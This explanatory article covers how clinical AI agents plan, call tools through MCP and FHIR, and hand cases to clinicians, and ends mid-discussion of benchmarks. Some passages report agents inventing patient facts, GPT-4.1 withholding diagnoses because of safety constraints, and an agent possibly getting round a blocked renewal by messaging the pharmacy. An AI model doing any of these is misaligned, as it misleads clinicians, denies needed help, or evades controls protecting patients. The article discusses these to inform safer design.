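# AI agents: how they plan and act through tools, and when they should hand over to a clinician

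## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a model that answers questions

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps. It takes in information, chooses an action, and uses the result to choose the next one. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots run on the same models, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters in medicine because an agent can order a test or prepare a prescription, and someone has to decide when it should stop and hand the case to a clinician.

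Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: "Can my blood pressure tablets be renewed?"

A question-answering model is a language model that returns one reply to one prompt and takes no action outside the conversation. Here it might reply that clinics can usually renew such tablets, that some want a recent blood pressure reading or blood test first, and that the patient should ask the practice. This may all be true, but the model has not looked up which tablets the patient takes or done anything to renew them.

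An agent given the same message can also use the clinic's electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, results, medicines and orders. (The clinic and its rules are imaginary.) The agent looks up the prescription and finds the drug and the dose. The clinic requires a potassium result from the past year before it renews that drug, so the agent looks up the laboratory results and finds a recent one in the normal range. It drafts a renewal and puts it in a doctor's queue for signature. Without a recent result, it would have drafted a request for a blood test instead. Each look-up and draft is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request and other software carries it out.

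An AI agent and a system that only answers questions could contain the same language model. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classed systems as agents by "system-level design rather than intrinsic model capabilities", and did not count a general-purpose model that someone had merely prompted with a medical question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools.

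### From the textbook agent to the current definitions

The word "agent" is much older than language models. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), a survey of the terminology for the French data protection authority CNIL, traces it to the Latin *agere*, to act, and gives robot vacuum cleaners and computer-game characters as early examples. The standard textbook definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is that an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This covers a thermostat, and arguably a chatbot too, if incoming text counts as perception and outgoing text as action, so the definition does not distinguish between the two replies to the patient above.

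Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a stricter definition in their 1995 paper *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, which listed four properties. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. It has social ability, meaning that it can interact with other agents and perhaps with people. It is reactive, responding in good time to changes around it. It is also proactive, taking the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding. They also described a stronger notion, in which researchers ascribe beliefs, intentions and obligations to the system. A question-answering model most clearly lacks initiative, since it does nothing further once it has replied. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places their paper in a wave of excitement in the late 20th century, when software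 agents looked like an imminent breakthrough.

Interest in agents returned with language models, and the definitions multiplied. Darous reports that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, found around ten of them in a report of February 2026. The short versions sound alike but differ on which particular systems count as agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". NIST refers to tools for "a range of discretionary actions", and the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* refers to systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy".

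A programmer might write a script that always fetches the prescription, then fetches the potassium result, then asks a language model to word the renewal. Anthropic would call this a workflow rather than an agent, because the model and tools run "through predefined code paths", though it counts both as "agentic systems". OpenAI similarly excludes simple chatbots and other applications that use a language model without letting it control how the task is carried out. The regulators that Darous quotes define agents more broadly. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) includes any software that carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy", which covers the script. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital affairs, includes systems that follow predefined rules as the lowest level of its five-level scale. The definitions probably differ because developers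 have to choose between two designs, while regulators want the rules to cover harmful systems whatever their architecture.

Sources also disagree about whether an agent needs memory. Ardic (2026), in a short review of clinical agents in *Frontiers in Digital Health*, holds that memory may support an agent's planning and tool use but is not essential in every implementation. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* counts it among four recurring components, with planning, action and reflection. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, expect an agent to track a patient continuously over time. Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in the glossary of *From chat to act*, distinguish short-term memory, which holds the current conversation, from long-term memory, which is a store that the agent can revisit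 across cases. This distinction resolves part of the disagreement. Any system that uses one result to choose its next step has to keep that result, so it needs some short-term memory, and only long-term memory remains in dispute. The renewal agent above could keep no record of the patient once the form reached the queue and still be an agent on Ardic's account, but not on that of Thongprayoon and colleagues.

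None of the definitions here specifies how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent, and the OECD refers only to "a degree". OpenAI contrasts agents with conventional software by their "high degree of independence", and NIST notes that people can deploy them "with little to no human oversight". Madrid-García and colleagues, however, include systems that need explicit human approval for critical actions. A chatbot with search is hard to classify because it calls a tool but changes nothing. Darous cites an article from Inria, the French computer science institute, that distinguishes agents by autonomy in action rather than mere access to information, which would exclude the chatbot. NIST similarly limits its request for comments to agents whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

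That criterion is useful but too narrow as a general definition. Suppose an agent works through ten years of notes, deciding after each one what to open next, and then returns a summary. It has pursued a goal over several steps without changing anything in the record. Choosing its next step and changing something outside itself are separate properties of an agent, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as the same.

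The term "agentic AI" adds to the confusion because sources use it differently. The OECD and Madrid-García and colleagues use it for several agents working together, NIST treats it as a synonym for AI agents, and Thongprayoon and colleagues use it for a general approach, of which clinical agents are one example. "AI agent" is the safer term and covers both single systems and groups.

### What medical papers call an agent

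Medical authors also use the word "agent" inconsistently. Thongprayoon and colleagues complain that the biomedical literature often conflates agents with predictive models, with rule-based decision support (software that fires an alert when a value crosses a threshold), and with chat interfaces. As Darous notes, people use "conversational agent" for everything from the simplest chatbot to systems that operate other software, so the word "agent" in a paper's title is weak evidence that the system does more than talk.

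The number of studies a literature review includes depends heavily on how it defines an agent. Xu and colleagues accepted a study if its system had any one of several features, among them steps whose output influenced later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory carried between steps, and coordination among several modules. They excluded single-turn question answering and kept 223 studies from 1,106 records. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) required each system to have a language model at its centre and to plan, retain intermediate results, call external tools and correct itself in a loop. It kept 43 of 1,070 records. *Les agents IA arrivent en médecine. Que faut-il en attendre ?* (2026), a French-language article for doctors, reports a still stricter review in *npj Digital Medicine* that kept seven of 984 publications.

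The share of results included was about 20% in one review, 4% in another and under 1% in the last. The definitions do not explain all of this variation, because Xu and colleagues searched Google Scholar and several computing libraries, Njei and colleagues searched PubMed, Web of Science and two preprint servers, and the search terms differed as well. But it is easy to find systems that meet one definition and not another. A fixed chain of two prompts, where the second works on the output of the first, appears to meet Xu and colleagues' definition. Njei and colleagues would reject it, along with any chatbot that retrieves documents before answering but does not direct its own search. Readers therefore need to know which of these systems the researchers tested to interpret a claim that "agents" do well or badly at a clinical task.

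### A scale of autonomy

Since the boundary is this soft, it makes more sense to ask how much a system may do than whether it deserves the name. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical software:

- A0, informational support
- A1, advisory decision support
- A2, human-confirmed execution
- A3, bounded delegated action
- A4, adaptive autonomous management

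The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, unlike at A1, the system prepares actions that software could execute, such as a completed order, but a human must give explicit, informed authorisation in each case before the action is executed. At A3, the system may act without anyone approving the individual case at the time.

Liu and Liu rate a task and an action within a particular workflow, not a product, so one piece of software can sit at several levels depending on what a hospital allows it to do. For the blood pressure tablets, the scale gives roughly the following levels.

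| System | What it does with the request | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Explains how renewals usually work | A0 |
| Chatbot with search | Finds current guidance and summarises it | A0 |
| Chatbot, with or without search | Advises the doctor whether to renew for this patient | A1 |
| Fixed workflow | Runs the same checks in the same order and fills in the renewal, which a doctor approves | A2 |
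| Agent | Chooses its own checks and fills in the renewal, which a doctor approves | A2 |
| Agent | Issues the renewal itself, for drugs on an agreed list | A3 |
| Agent | Manages the treatment over months and changes its approach as readings come in | A4 |

The fixed workflow and the agent share a level because Liu and Liu's scale measures who has the authority to execute an action. If a hospital let the fixed script issue renewals without a signature, the script would be at A3, above an agent that waits for the doctor. A scale from the model-sharing company Hugging Face measures the other dimension. As Darous summarises it, a system reaches the first level of agency when the model's output directs what happens next in the program, and the top level when it coordinates several agents. An engineer debugging the renewal agent would want the Hugging Face scale. For the patient, authority matters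 more, because a wrong prescription does the same harm whether a script or an agent sent it.

A3 is already being tested. According to *Les agents IA arrivent en médecine*, the state of Utah has been testing an agent from the company Doctronic since January 2026. The agent renews prescriptions on its own for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and a physician reviews the first 250 decisions in each class. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, argues for less autonomy, with an agent that prepares low-risk, routine packages of work for a clinician to review, which resembles A2. Liu and Liu themselves treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

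Their scale is a proposal in a viewpoint article. They leave it to independent evaluation to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level, and whether using the scale improves care. The scale's underlying principle has support in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, which makes the related argument that the evidence and oversight an agent needs should grow with the range of actions it can take.

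### Escalation, clarification and abstention

An agent that reaches a difficulty can do several things other than press on, and papers do not always keep them apart.

An AI agent can ask a clarification question. For example, if a patient asks to renew "my tablets" and the record lists two blood pressure drugs, the agent asks which one is running out. When the patient answers, the agent continues with the renewal without having handed the case over.

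An agent can escalate, which means passing the case or the action to a human who has authority over it. Suppose the patient's potassium result is well above normal, and she adds that she fainted on Tuesday. The agent stops the renewal and sends the case to the duty doctor with the result and the patient's message. This transfer, including the information sent with it, is called the handoff.

An AI agent can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act whether or not anyone else takes over. Xu and colleagues describe TrustEHRAgent, which answers queries about health records. It estimates its confidence in each output and withholds those with low confidence. If a doctor asks which patients on a ward have failing kidneys, a withheld answer is better than a wrong list, and the doctor can go and check. But a patient at home who gets no answer may conclude that nothing is wrong.

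In practice, a clarification question, an escalation and an abstention can be told apart by who is responsible for the case afterwards. The agent keeps the case after asking a clarification question, a named person or team takes it after an escalation, and nobody may have it after an abstention. An agent can abstain and escalate together, and in clinical work it often should, but researchers can't tell from the number of abstentions alone how many cases reached a doctor.

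A compulsory signature also differs from escalation. At level A2 the doctor sees every renewal, whatever the agent found, so the agent decides nothing about a case by submitting it. Escalation is a choice, so the agent can make two kinds of error. It can keep a case that should have gone to a human (a missed escalation) or send one that it could safely have handled (an unnecessary escalation). The term "handoff" can mislead here, because OpenAI's guide uses it for a transfer from one agent to another, with no human involved.

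### Why escalation is not part of the definition

A system that never hands over to a human is still an agent. Ardic describes human oversight as "a safeguard for clinical deployment rather than an intrinsic capability". Russell and Norvig's older definition does not require a supervisor, and Wooldridge and Jennings made operating without direct human intervention part of theirs. Anthropic writes only that agents can pause for human feedback and may return to the user for information or judgement.

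OpenAI's guide comes closest to making handover part of what defines an agent. It lists, among an agent's core characteristics, the ability in case of failure to "halt execution and transfer control back to the user". But it presents these characteristics as what lets an agent act reliably, which reads more like a description of a good agent than a condition of being one. It also gives "hand-off a customer service ticket to a human" as an example of an action tool, alongside sending emails and updating records. In that design, escalation is another action the agent can take if its developers have supplied the tool. Thongprayoon and colleagues do include constraints that enforce human oversight in their definition of a clinical agent, with escalation among the actions it may take. They add that these constraints distinguish clinical agents from unrestricted autonomous systems, which implies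 that unrestricted systems also exist.

Handover should also be kept out of the definition of an agent because otherwise a system that renewed every prescription without ever consulting a doctor would not count as an agent, and statistics on agents would omit its missed escalations. Whether an agent escalates when it should is something to measure, and whether law or professional rules require it to is a separate question.

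Knowing when to hand over to a clinician matters more for systems that act than for systems that advise. A clinician who reads a chatbot's recommendation can catch a mistake and decide whether to follow the advice. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* observes that an agentic system may start the action itself. By the time anyone looks, an agent's mistake may already be a sent message or a wrongly completed form, so the agent has to bring in a human before it acts.

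## How an agent carries out a task, step by step

An agent's language model acts through the software around it, which Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, calls the harness. The harness does not reason, but it strongly shapes what the model can do. The model and the software work in a repeated cycle, the agent loop, which looks roughly like this:

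```
context = goal + instructions + list of tools + patient's message
repeat up to 20 times:
    action = model(context)
    if action is a final answer:            send it and stop
    if action is a request to escalate:     hand the case to a human and stop
    if a rule reserves action for a human:  hand the case to a human and stop
    if the agent lacks permission:          result = error message
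    otherwise:                              result = run(action)
    context = context + action + result
stop: budget used up
```

The context is everything the software sends to the model in that round. The model is used only in the line `action = model(context)`, where it proposes what to do next. The software carries out the other lines, so a developer can fix in advance what they do, but can only influence what the model proposes.

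The limit of 20 rounds is a budget. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that budgets can also limit time, money or the amount of text the model processes. Simply stopping at the last line would be an abstention, so in a clinic a careful designer would make that line hand the case to a human too.

### What the model perceives and remembers

A language model's only input is its context. For an agent that renews prescriptions, the context begins with the instructions and the patient's message, and each tool result adds to it. The context can also include images. Xu and colleagues describe how an encoder turns the pixels into numbers that the model processes together with the text. A scanned pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, too many to process this way, so in some systems one agent inspects a low-resolution overview and directs other agents to zoom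 in on selected regions.

The model keeps nothing between rounds, so the software sends the whole context again each time. This context serves as the agent's short-term memory. It can't exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call. Anything that has to last longer goes into a database or a summary outside the model. Kantor adds that the software may repeat key instructions at intervals, because a model can drift away from them over a long task.

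Xu and colleagues sort long-term memory by what it holds. Episodic memory records particular events, such as a patient's complaint in June that her tablets upset her stomach. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as which drugs require a kidney test. An agent can also store successful past runs and use them as examples. Any of these memories can mislead the agent. For example, if a summary keeps the value of a kidney test but drops the date, the agent cannot tell that the result is old.

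### Planning ahead or one step at a time

An agent can plan the whole task before it starts. Xu and colleagues give the example of the Personal Health Agent, which analyses data from wearable devices. When a user asks whether she is getting fitter, it plans to select three months of activity data, compute her average running speed for each week and fit a trend line. Other agents choose each step only after seeing the previous result.

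Someone can check a complete plan before the agent acts on it. Qi and colleagues put a verification step at this point, where software tests the plan against the agent's constraints. But a plan can't cover every result. "Read the medicine list, fetch the kidney function, draft the renewal" is sensible until the kidney result turns out to be out of date. An agent that plans one step at a time can respond to this, but it never produces a full plan for anyone to approve. Many designs combine the approaches by drafting a plan and revising it as results arrive.

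### Where the loop came from

The best-known early version for language models is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, observed that researchers had mostly studied the two abilities separately. In their notation, an agent at step *t* chooses an action *a*ₜ on the basis of its context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation, such as a search result. Their change was to count any piece of text as a possible action. They called such a text a thought. A thought does nothing to the outside world, but it joins the context, so later steps can use it.

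The ReAct paper tested combining reasoning with actions in PaLM, a Google model. PaLM could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, it scored 60.9% with reasoning and actions, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, the combination scored slightly lower than reasoning alone (27.4% against 29.4%).

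Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of failures when the model used reasoning alone and none when it used ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same steps. Another 23% occurred when a search returned nothing useful and the model had difficulty recovering.

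A later paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes ReAct's performance in sequential tasks, such as the text game AlfWorld, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to alternating thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, affected the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of making models plan better, but an agent needs the loop itself however well or badly it plans.

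ReAct's model learned to use its tools from a few examples in the prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to decide when a tool would help. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The model used each one through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another.

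The training began with ordinary web text, into which a language model inserted possible tool calls. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence reports that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, and a call to the calculator appears just before the percentage. Software ran each call. The researchers then measured the model's loss on the words that followed, which is high when the model predicts them badly. They kept a call only if

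*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ.

Here *L*⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, *L*⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but not its result, and τ is a threshold. The result had to make the following text noticeably easier to predict. Finally, they trained the model on the text with the remaining calls.

Toolformer beat the best comparison model of the same size by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points at completing three sets of factual statements. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. But Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly. Toolformer therefore could not use one result to choose the next call, so it lacked the loop that makes a system an agent. Its training also rewarded calls that helped predict text, rather than teaching it to identify decisions that need a doctor.

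### Tool calls today

ReAct and Toolformer each had their own format for tool calls. Anthropic introduced a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP is now widely used, and its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out how a call works. A program that offers tools, the server, supplies a list with a name, a description and the required inputs for each one. The agent's software shows this list to the model, which might then write the following call (an invented example):

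```
{ "name": "get_lab_results",
  "arguments": { "patient": "1042", "test": "eGFR" } }
```

The software sends the call to the server and adds the result to the context. If the model has written a date in the wrong format, the server returns an explanation, and the model can correct the call and try again. Since the July release, the protocol has kept no session between calls, so an agent changing a renewal it drafted earlier has to copy the draft's identifier from its context into the new call.

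MCP is a general protocol, but medicine has its own standard for exchanging health records between programs, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which the standards organisation HL7 maintains. FHIR divides a record into resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, and a prescription is a MedicationRequest, which HL7 describes as a request for both the supply of a medicine and the instructions for taking it. An MCP tool can translate the model's call into a FHIR request to the clinic's record system.

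### Separating reading from writing

A program needs permission from the record system before it can use FHIR data. HL7's *SMART App Launch* expresses each permission as a type of resource followed by letters for create, read, update, delete and search. With `patient/Observation.rs`, an agent can read and search a patient's observations but can't change them. HL7's older *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* offered only "read" and "write", and "write" included deletion.

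Permissions can be even narrower. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* advises programs to request only the access they need, and shows how to limit it to one patient's laboratory results. A renewal agent with read-only access can't issue a prescription, even if its model generates the request by mistake, because the record system will reject it.

HL7 gives each MedicationRequest a status, such as draft or active, and an intent, such as proposal, plan or order. Permission to create a request doesn't by itself limit either one, so a clinic that wants a doctor to sign every renewal also has to make sure that the agent's requests stay in draft until the doctor signs.

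A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat. The agent's software might then run read-only tools automatically and ask for confirmation before running destructive ones. Unlike permissions, these labels are only hints and don't restrict what a tool can do. In a March 2026 post, MCP's maintainers point out that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. They advise developers to enforce guarantees through deterministic controls, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time.

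Restricted access can make missing data hard to interpret. HL7 warns that a program may receive results that the record system has filtered or redacted. An agent that finds no recent kidney test therefore can't always tell whether the patient hasn't had one or the agent lacks permission to see it.

### A medication renewal, step by step

Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a patient asks the imaginary clinic to renew her metformin, a diabetes drug, and mentions that she has three days' supply left. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so the clinic requires a kidney function result from the past 12 months. The usual measure is the eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood.

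*Illustration: the patient, the tools and the results are invented, and the calls are simplified.*

| Step | Tool call | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_medicines(patient="1042")` | Metformin 500 mg, twice a day, active | Read medicines |
| 2 | `get_lab_results(patient="1042", test="eGFR")` | 52 (below normal), 5 August 2025 | Read laboratory results |
| 3 | `months_between("2025-08-05", "2026-10-07")` | 14 | None |

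The result is two months too old, and it was already below normal. The agent now has four options.

| Option | Tool call | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | `ask_patient("Have you had a blood test elsewhere since August 2025?")` | The agent keeps the case and waits for an answer |
| Order a test | `order_test(patient="1042", test="eGFR")` | The agent keeps the case, but the tablets may run out before the result arrives |
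| Refuse | `reply("I cannot renew this prescription.")` | Nobody may have the case |
| Escalate | `escalate(to="duty doctor", reason="eGFR 52, 14 months old", supply="3 days")` | The doctor has the case and the facts needed to decide |

The question is worth asking because another hospital may have tested her and the agent may not be able to see the result. Ordering a test requires permission to write, which the agent has not needed so far. It also doesn't extend her three days' supply of tablets. A doctor could prescribe enough to last until the result arrives, but the agent can't make that exception itself under the clinic's rule. The agent can also combine options, for example by ordering the test and escalating at once. Choosing among the options is a problem in decision theory, and the best choice depends on how likely and how serious each kind of mistake is.

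### How errors carry forward

Suppose that in step 2 the agent had fetched the result of another patient with the same surname, whose kidneys were normal last month. Every later step could be correct and the renewal would still be unsafe. Kantor regards such compounding errors as the main danger of agents, and Qi and colleagues warn that a minor early mistake can cascade into a serious action. Both argue from how agents work, and Kantor notes that researchers have not yet studied the problem rigorously.

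Long tasks are difficult because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step in a 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 99% per step it is 82%, and at 95% it is only 36%.

In practice, the steps affect each other. One wrong patient number spoils everything that follows, and a complicated record makes every step harder. The 67% still holds if 98% is each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. If 98% is instead an average over all steps and all patients, the share of error-free runs depends on how the errors are distributed. When no two errors occur in the same run, 40% of runs contain an error and 60% don't, but when all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, 98% are error-free.

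The average can therefore hide the patients who most need a clinician. Suppose nine in ten patients are routine, with 99.9% reliability per step, and one in ten is complicated, with 81%. The average reliability per step is 98%, and about 88% of all 20-step runs succeed. But the agent completes 98% of the routine runs without error and fewer than 2% of the complicated ones. The agent should hand over the complicated patients, but the clinic could not tell this from the average reliability or the overall success rate.

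Checks and retries can change the figures a great deal. The next table again uses 20 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success. It assumes a check after each step that catches nine errors in ten and raises no false alarms.

| After each step | Finished correctly | Sent to a human | Finished with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Check, then escalate if it finds an error | 67% | 30% | 3% |
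| Check, then retry once if it finds an error | 95% | 0% | 5% |

The 95% figure for retrying assumes that the second attempt has a fresh 98% chance of success, but a model that misread an ambiguous note the first time will probably misread it again. A check works best when it relies on something other than the model's own reading, such as a program that compares two dates. Retrying is also riskier for some actions. An agent can safely read a laboratory result twice, but if the connection fails just after it issues a prescription, a retry may issue a second one. This is why MCP has a label for tools that are safe to repeat.

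An agent can sometimes recover from a failed step, for example by trying another search after a bad one. The share of error-free runs is therefore not the same as the agent's success rate, which researchers have to measure directly.

### Where an escalation rule can sit

The simplest escalation rule relies on the model's own judgement. The developer instructs the model to stop and involve a doctor when it is unsure or the case looks serious. This can cover situations nobody foresaw, such as a patient mentioning in passing that she fainted. But it works only if the model recognises the problem. Even then, the model may just tell the patient to see a doctor, without passing the case to one.

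A developer can solve the delivery problem by making escalation a tool, like the `escalate` call in the illustration. The tool can require a reason, the relevant results and a level of urgency. The software can then put the case in a doctor's queue and record it, so the clinic can count and review escalations. The model still decides whether to call the tool, so it can fail to escalate a case when it should.

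The last place for a handover rule is the surrounding software, in the line of the loop that reserves certain actions for a human. Whenever the model proposes a metformin renewal, the software looks up the date of the last kidney test and, if it is more than 12 months old, sends the case to the duty doctor. The model can't skip this check, which works even if the model never looked at the kidney result. The software can also hand over a case when the agent reaches its step limit. Yao and colleagues capped their agent at seven steps on HotpotQA, and fewer than 1% of its correct answers took all seven, so an agent that is still working at its limit may well be failing at the task.

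Software rules have weaknesses too. A rule that compares dates will miss the fainting, which is mentioned only in the patient's message. Rules also have to cover every way the agent could get the same result. If the software blocks `draft_renewal` but lets the agent send free-text messages to the pharmacy, the agent may be able to request the tablets that way.

MCP now has a mechanism that could support such a rule. A server can respond to a tool call by requesting further input, such as a confirmation, and complete the action only after receiving it. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. However, the person who confirms is normally the user, who in the renewal example is the patient. Her agreement is not an escalation, because she has no authority to approve her own prescription. The clinic has to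 send the request to a doctor and make sure the model can't supply the answer itself.

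## Simulated clinical work: agents compared with single answers

An agent's extra steps take time and computation. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether these steps help by giving Meta's Llama-4 model the same medical questions twice, once on its own and once inside an agent.

### The same model with and without an agent

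The researchers' main agent was OpenManus, open-source software that lets Llama-4 browse the web, run code and edit files. They also tested Manus, the commercial system OpenManus is based on. For comparison, they ran Llama-4 alone and four other models without agent software: GPT-4.1, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and MedGemma, a version of Gemma-3 with extra medical training.

In two of the three tests, a model can answer each question in one reply. MedAgentsBench has 862 multiple-choice questions, each answered correctly by fewer than half of a panel of models. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many fields, and the study used the 280 on biology and medicine, 58 of them with images. The third test, AgentClinic, simulates a consultation, so even a model without agent software has to ask questions over several turns.

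The table compares Llama-4 alone with the best version of OpenManus on each test. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a common measure of computation.

| Test | Llama-4 alone | Best OpenManus version | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentsBench | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 → 29,150 | 0.08 → 20.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 5.0% | 8.6% | 1,061 → 14,837 | 7.0 → 11.3 |
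| Humanity's Last Exam, images | 10.3% | 15.5% | 2,129 → 20,022 | 5.1 → 13.4 |
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,556 → 168,957 | 32.2 → 68.9 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 21.0% | 28.0% | 14,885 → 184,227 | 25.0 → 102.2 |

Only the gain on MedAgentsBench was statistically significant. It works out at roughly 400,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. GPT-4.1 alone scored 28.8% on the same questions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the agent's score, and used 274 tokens per question. Switching to a better model therefore gave most of the benefit for about a hundredth of the computation. (The difference in time on this test is probably exaggerated. Llama-4's 0.08 seconds implies that it processed text over 20 times faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because it handled many questions at once.)

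Picking the best version also overstates the agent's performance. Unmodified OpenManus scored 48.1% on the AgentClinic exam cases, below Llama-4 alone, and answered three of the 58 image questions correctly, while Llama-4 answered six correctly. Manus scored 16.1% on MedAgentsBench, lower than Llama-4 without tools.

The remaining gains may not all come from planning. OpenManus could search the web, and the questions come from public collections, so it may sometimes have found the answer online rather than working it out. The improved versions for AgentClinic also had worked examples in their instructions and a filter for invented facts, and the models on their own had neither.

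The agents needed the filter because, in 97% of the exam cases, unmodified OpenManus assumed an answer the patient had not given or a test result it had not requested. On the same cases, the filter in the most customised version blocked 367 of 461 such inventions, about 80%, and the rest affected 36% of cases. Accuracy was not significantly lower in the affected cases, possibly because an invented fact sometimes prompted the agent to gather more information. The 89.9% reduction that the study's abstract attributes to safeguards comes from comparing the 1,516 inventions the original version produced with the 155 that got through in the most customised version.

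Liu, Carrero and colleagues conclude that agents improve accuracy modestly at a substantial cost, and are not yet robust, efficient or reliable enough for routine clinical use. Llama-4 and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, so the scores are out of date. But anyone who claims that an agent improves clinical decisions should still have to show that a better model alone would not do the same.

### Questioning a simulated patient

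In AgentClinic, a model has to gather the facts needed for a diagnosis, which a written exam case normally provides. The model under test plays the doctor, while other language models play the patient, supply test results on request and moderate. The doctor has up to 20 turns to ask questions, order tests and name a diagnosis, and may learn of a symptom such as fainting only by asking.

Diagnosis is much harder in simulated consultations than in static questions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original AgentClinic work, accuracy could drop to a tenth of its level on the static version of the task. Liu, Carrero and colleagues cite accuracy of 86.1% for GPT-4 on medical licensing questions and 34.2% for the later GPT-4o in simulated consultations. This is only a rough comparison because the models and cases differ.

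Some of the drop comes from models that never reach a diagnosis. MedGemma ran out of turns in every case. GPT-4.1 diagnosed 1.4% of the exam cases correctly and gave no diagnosis in more than 90% of cases with images. The study attributes GPT-4.1's poor results to its internal safety constraints. If that is right, AgentClinic scored some abstentions the same way as wrong diagnoses.

Newer models score far higher. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that across four AgentClinic collections, their own medical model, Cura 1T, diagnosed 79.6% of cases correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 79.4%, and GPT-5.5 68.4%. Because they changed the test to have the model order examinations and submit its diagnosis through tool calls, these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also give no scores for the same cases written out in full, so it is unclear how large the gap between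 the two formats is now.

Their training record suggests that answering a complete case and gathering the facts for one are partly separate skills. The model they started from often diagnosed patients before finishing the examination. Training it on single-reply reasoning did not teach it to conduct consultations well, and they discarded that attempt. Training on whole consultations raised its score from 75.4% to 80.7%.

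### Reading and changing a simulated record

Work in a health record requires tool calls, so there is no single answer to compare an agent with. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often an agent gets tasks right in a simulated record system. The system holds the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, and the agent accesses them through FHIR, as it probably would in a real clinic.

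Two physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. Half only require the agent to retrieve data, such as a patient's latest magnesium result or average blood glucose over 24 hours. The other half require it to change the record, such as by documenting a blood pressure, making a referral or ordering a drug. In one task, the agent must check a patient's potassium and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 units of replacement for every 0.1 below it. With a threshold of 3.5, a result of 3.2 calls for 30 units.

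The agent has one attempt at each task and at most eight rounds. For retrieval tasks, software compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For tasks that change the record, it checks the content of the agent's request against rules written for that task but never carries out the change. The agent receives a message that its request succeeded, whether or not it meets the rules. Leaving the record untouched avoids a restart of about 90 seconds after every task.

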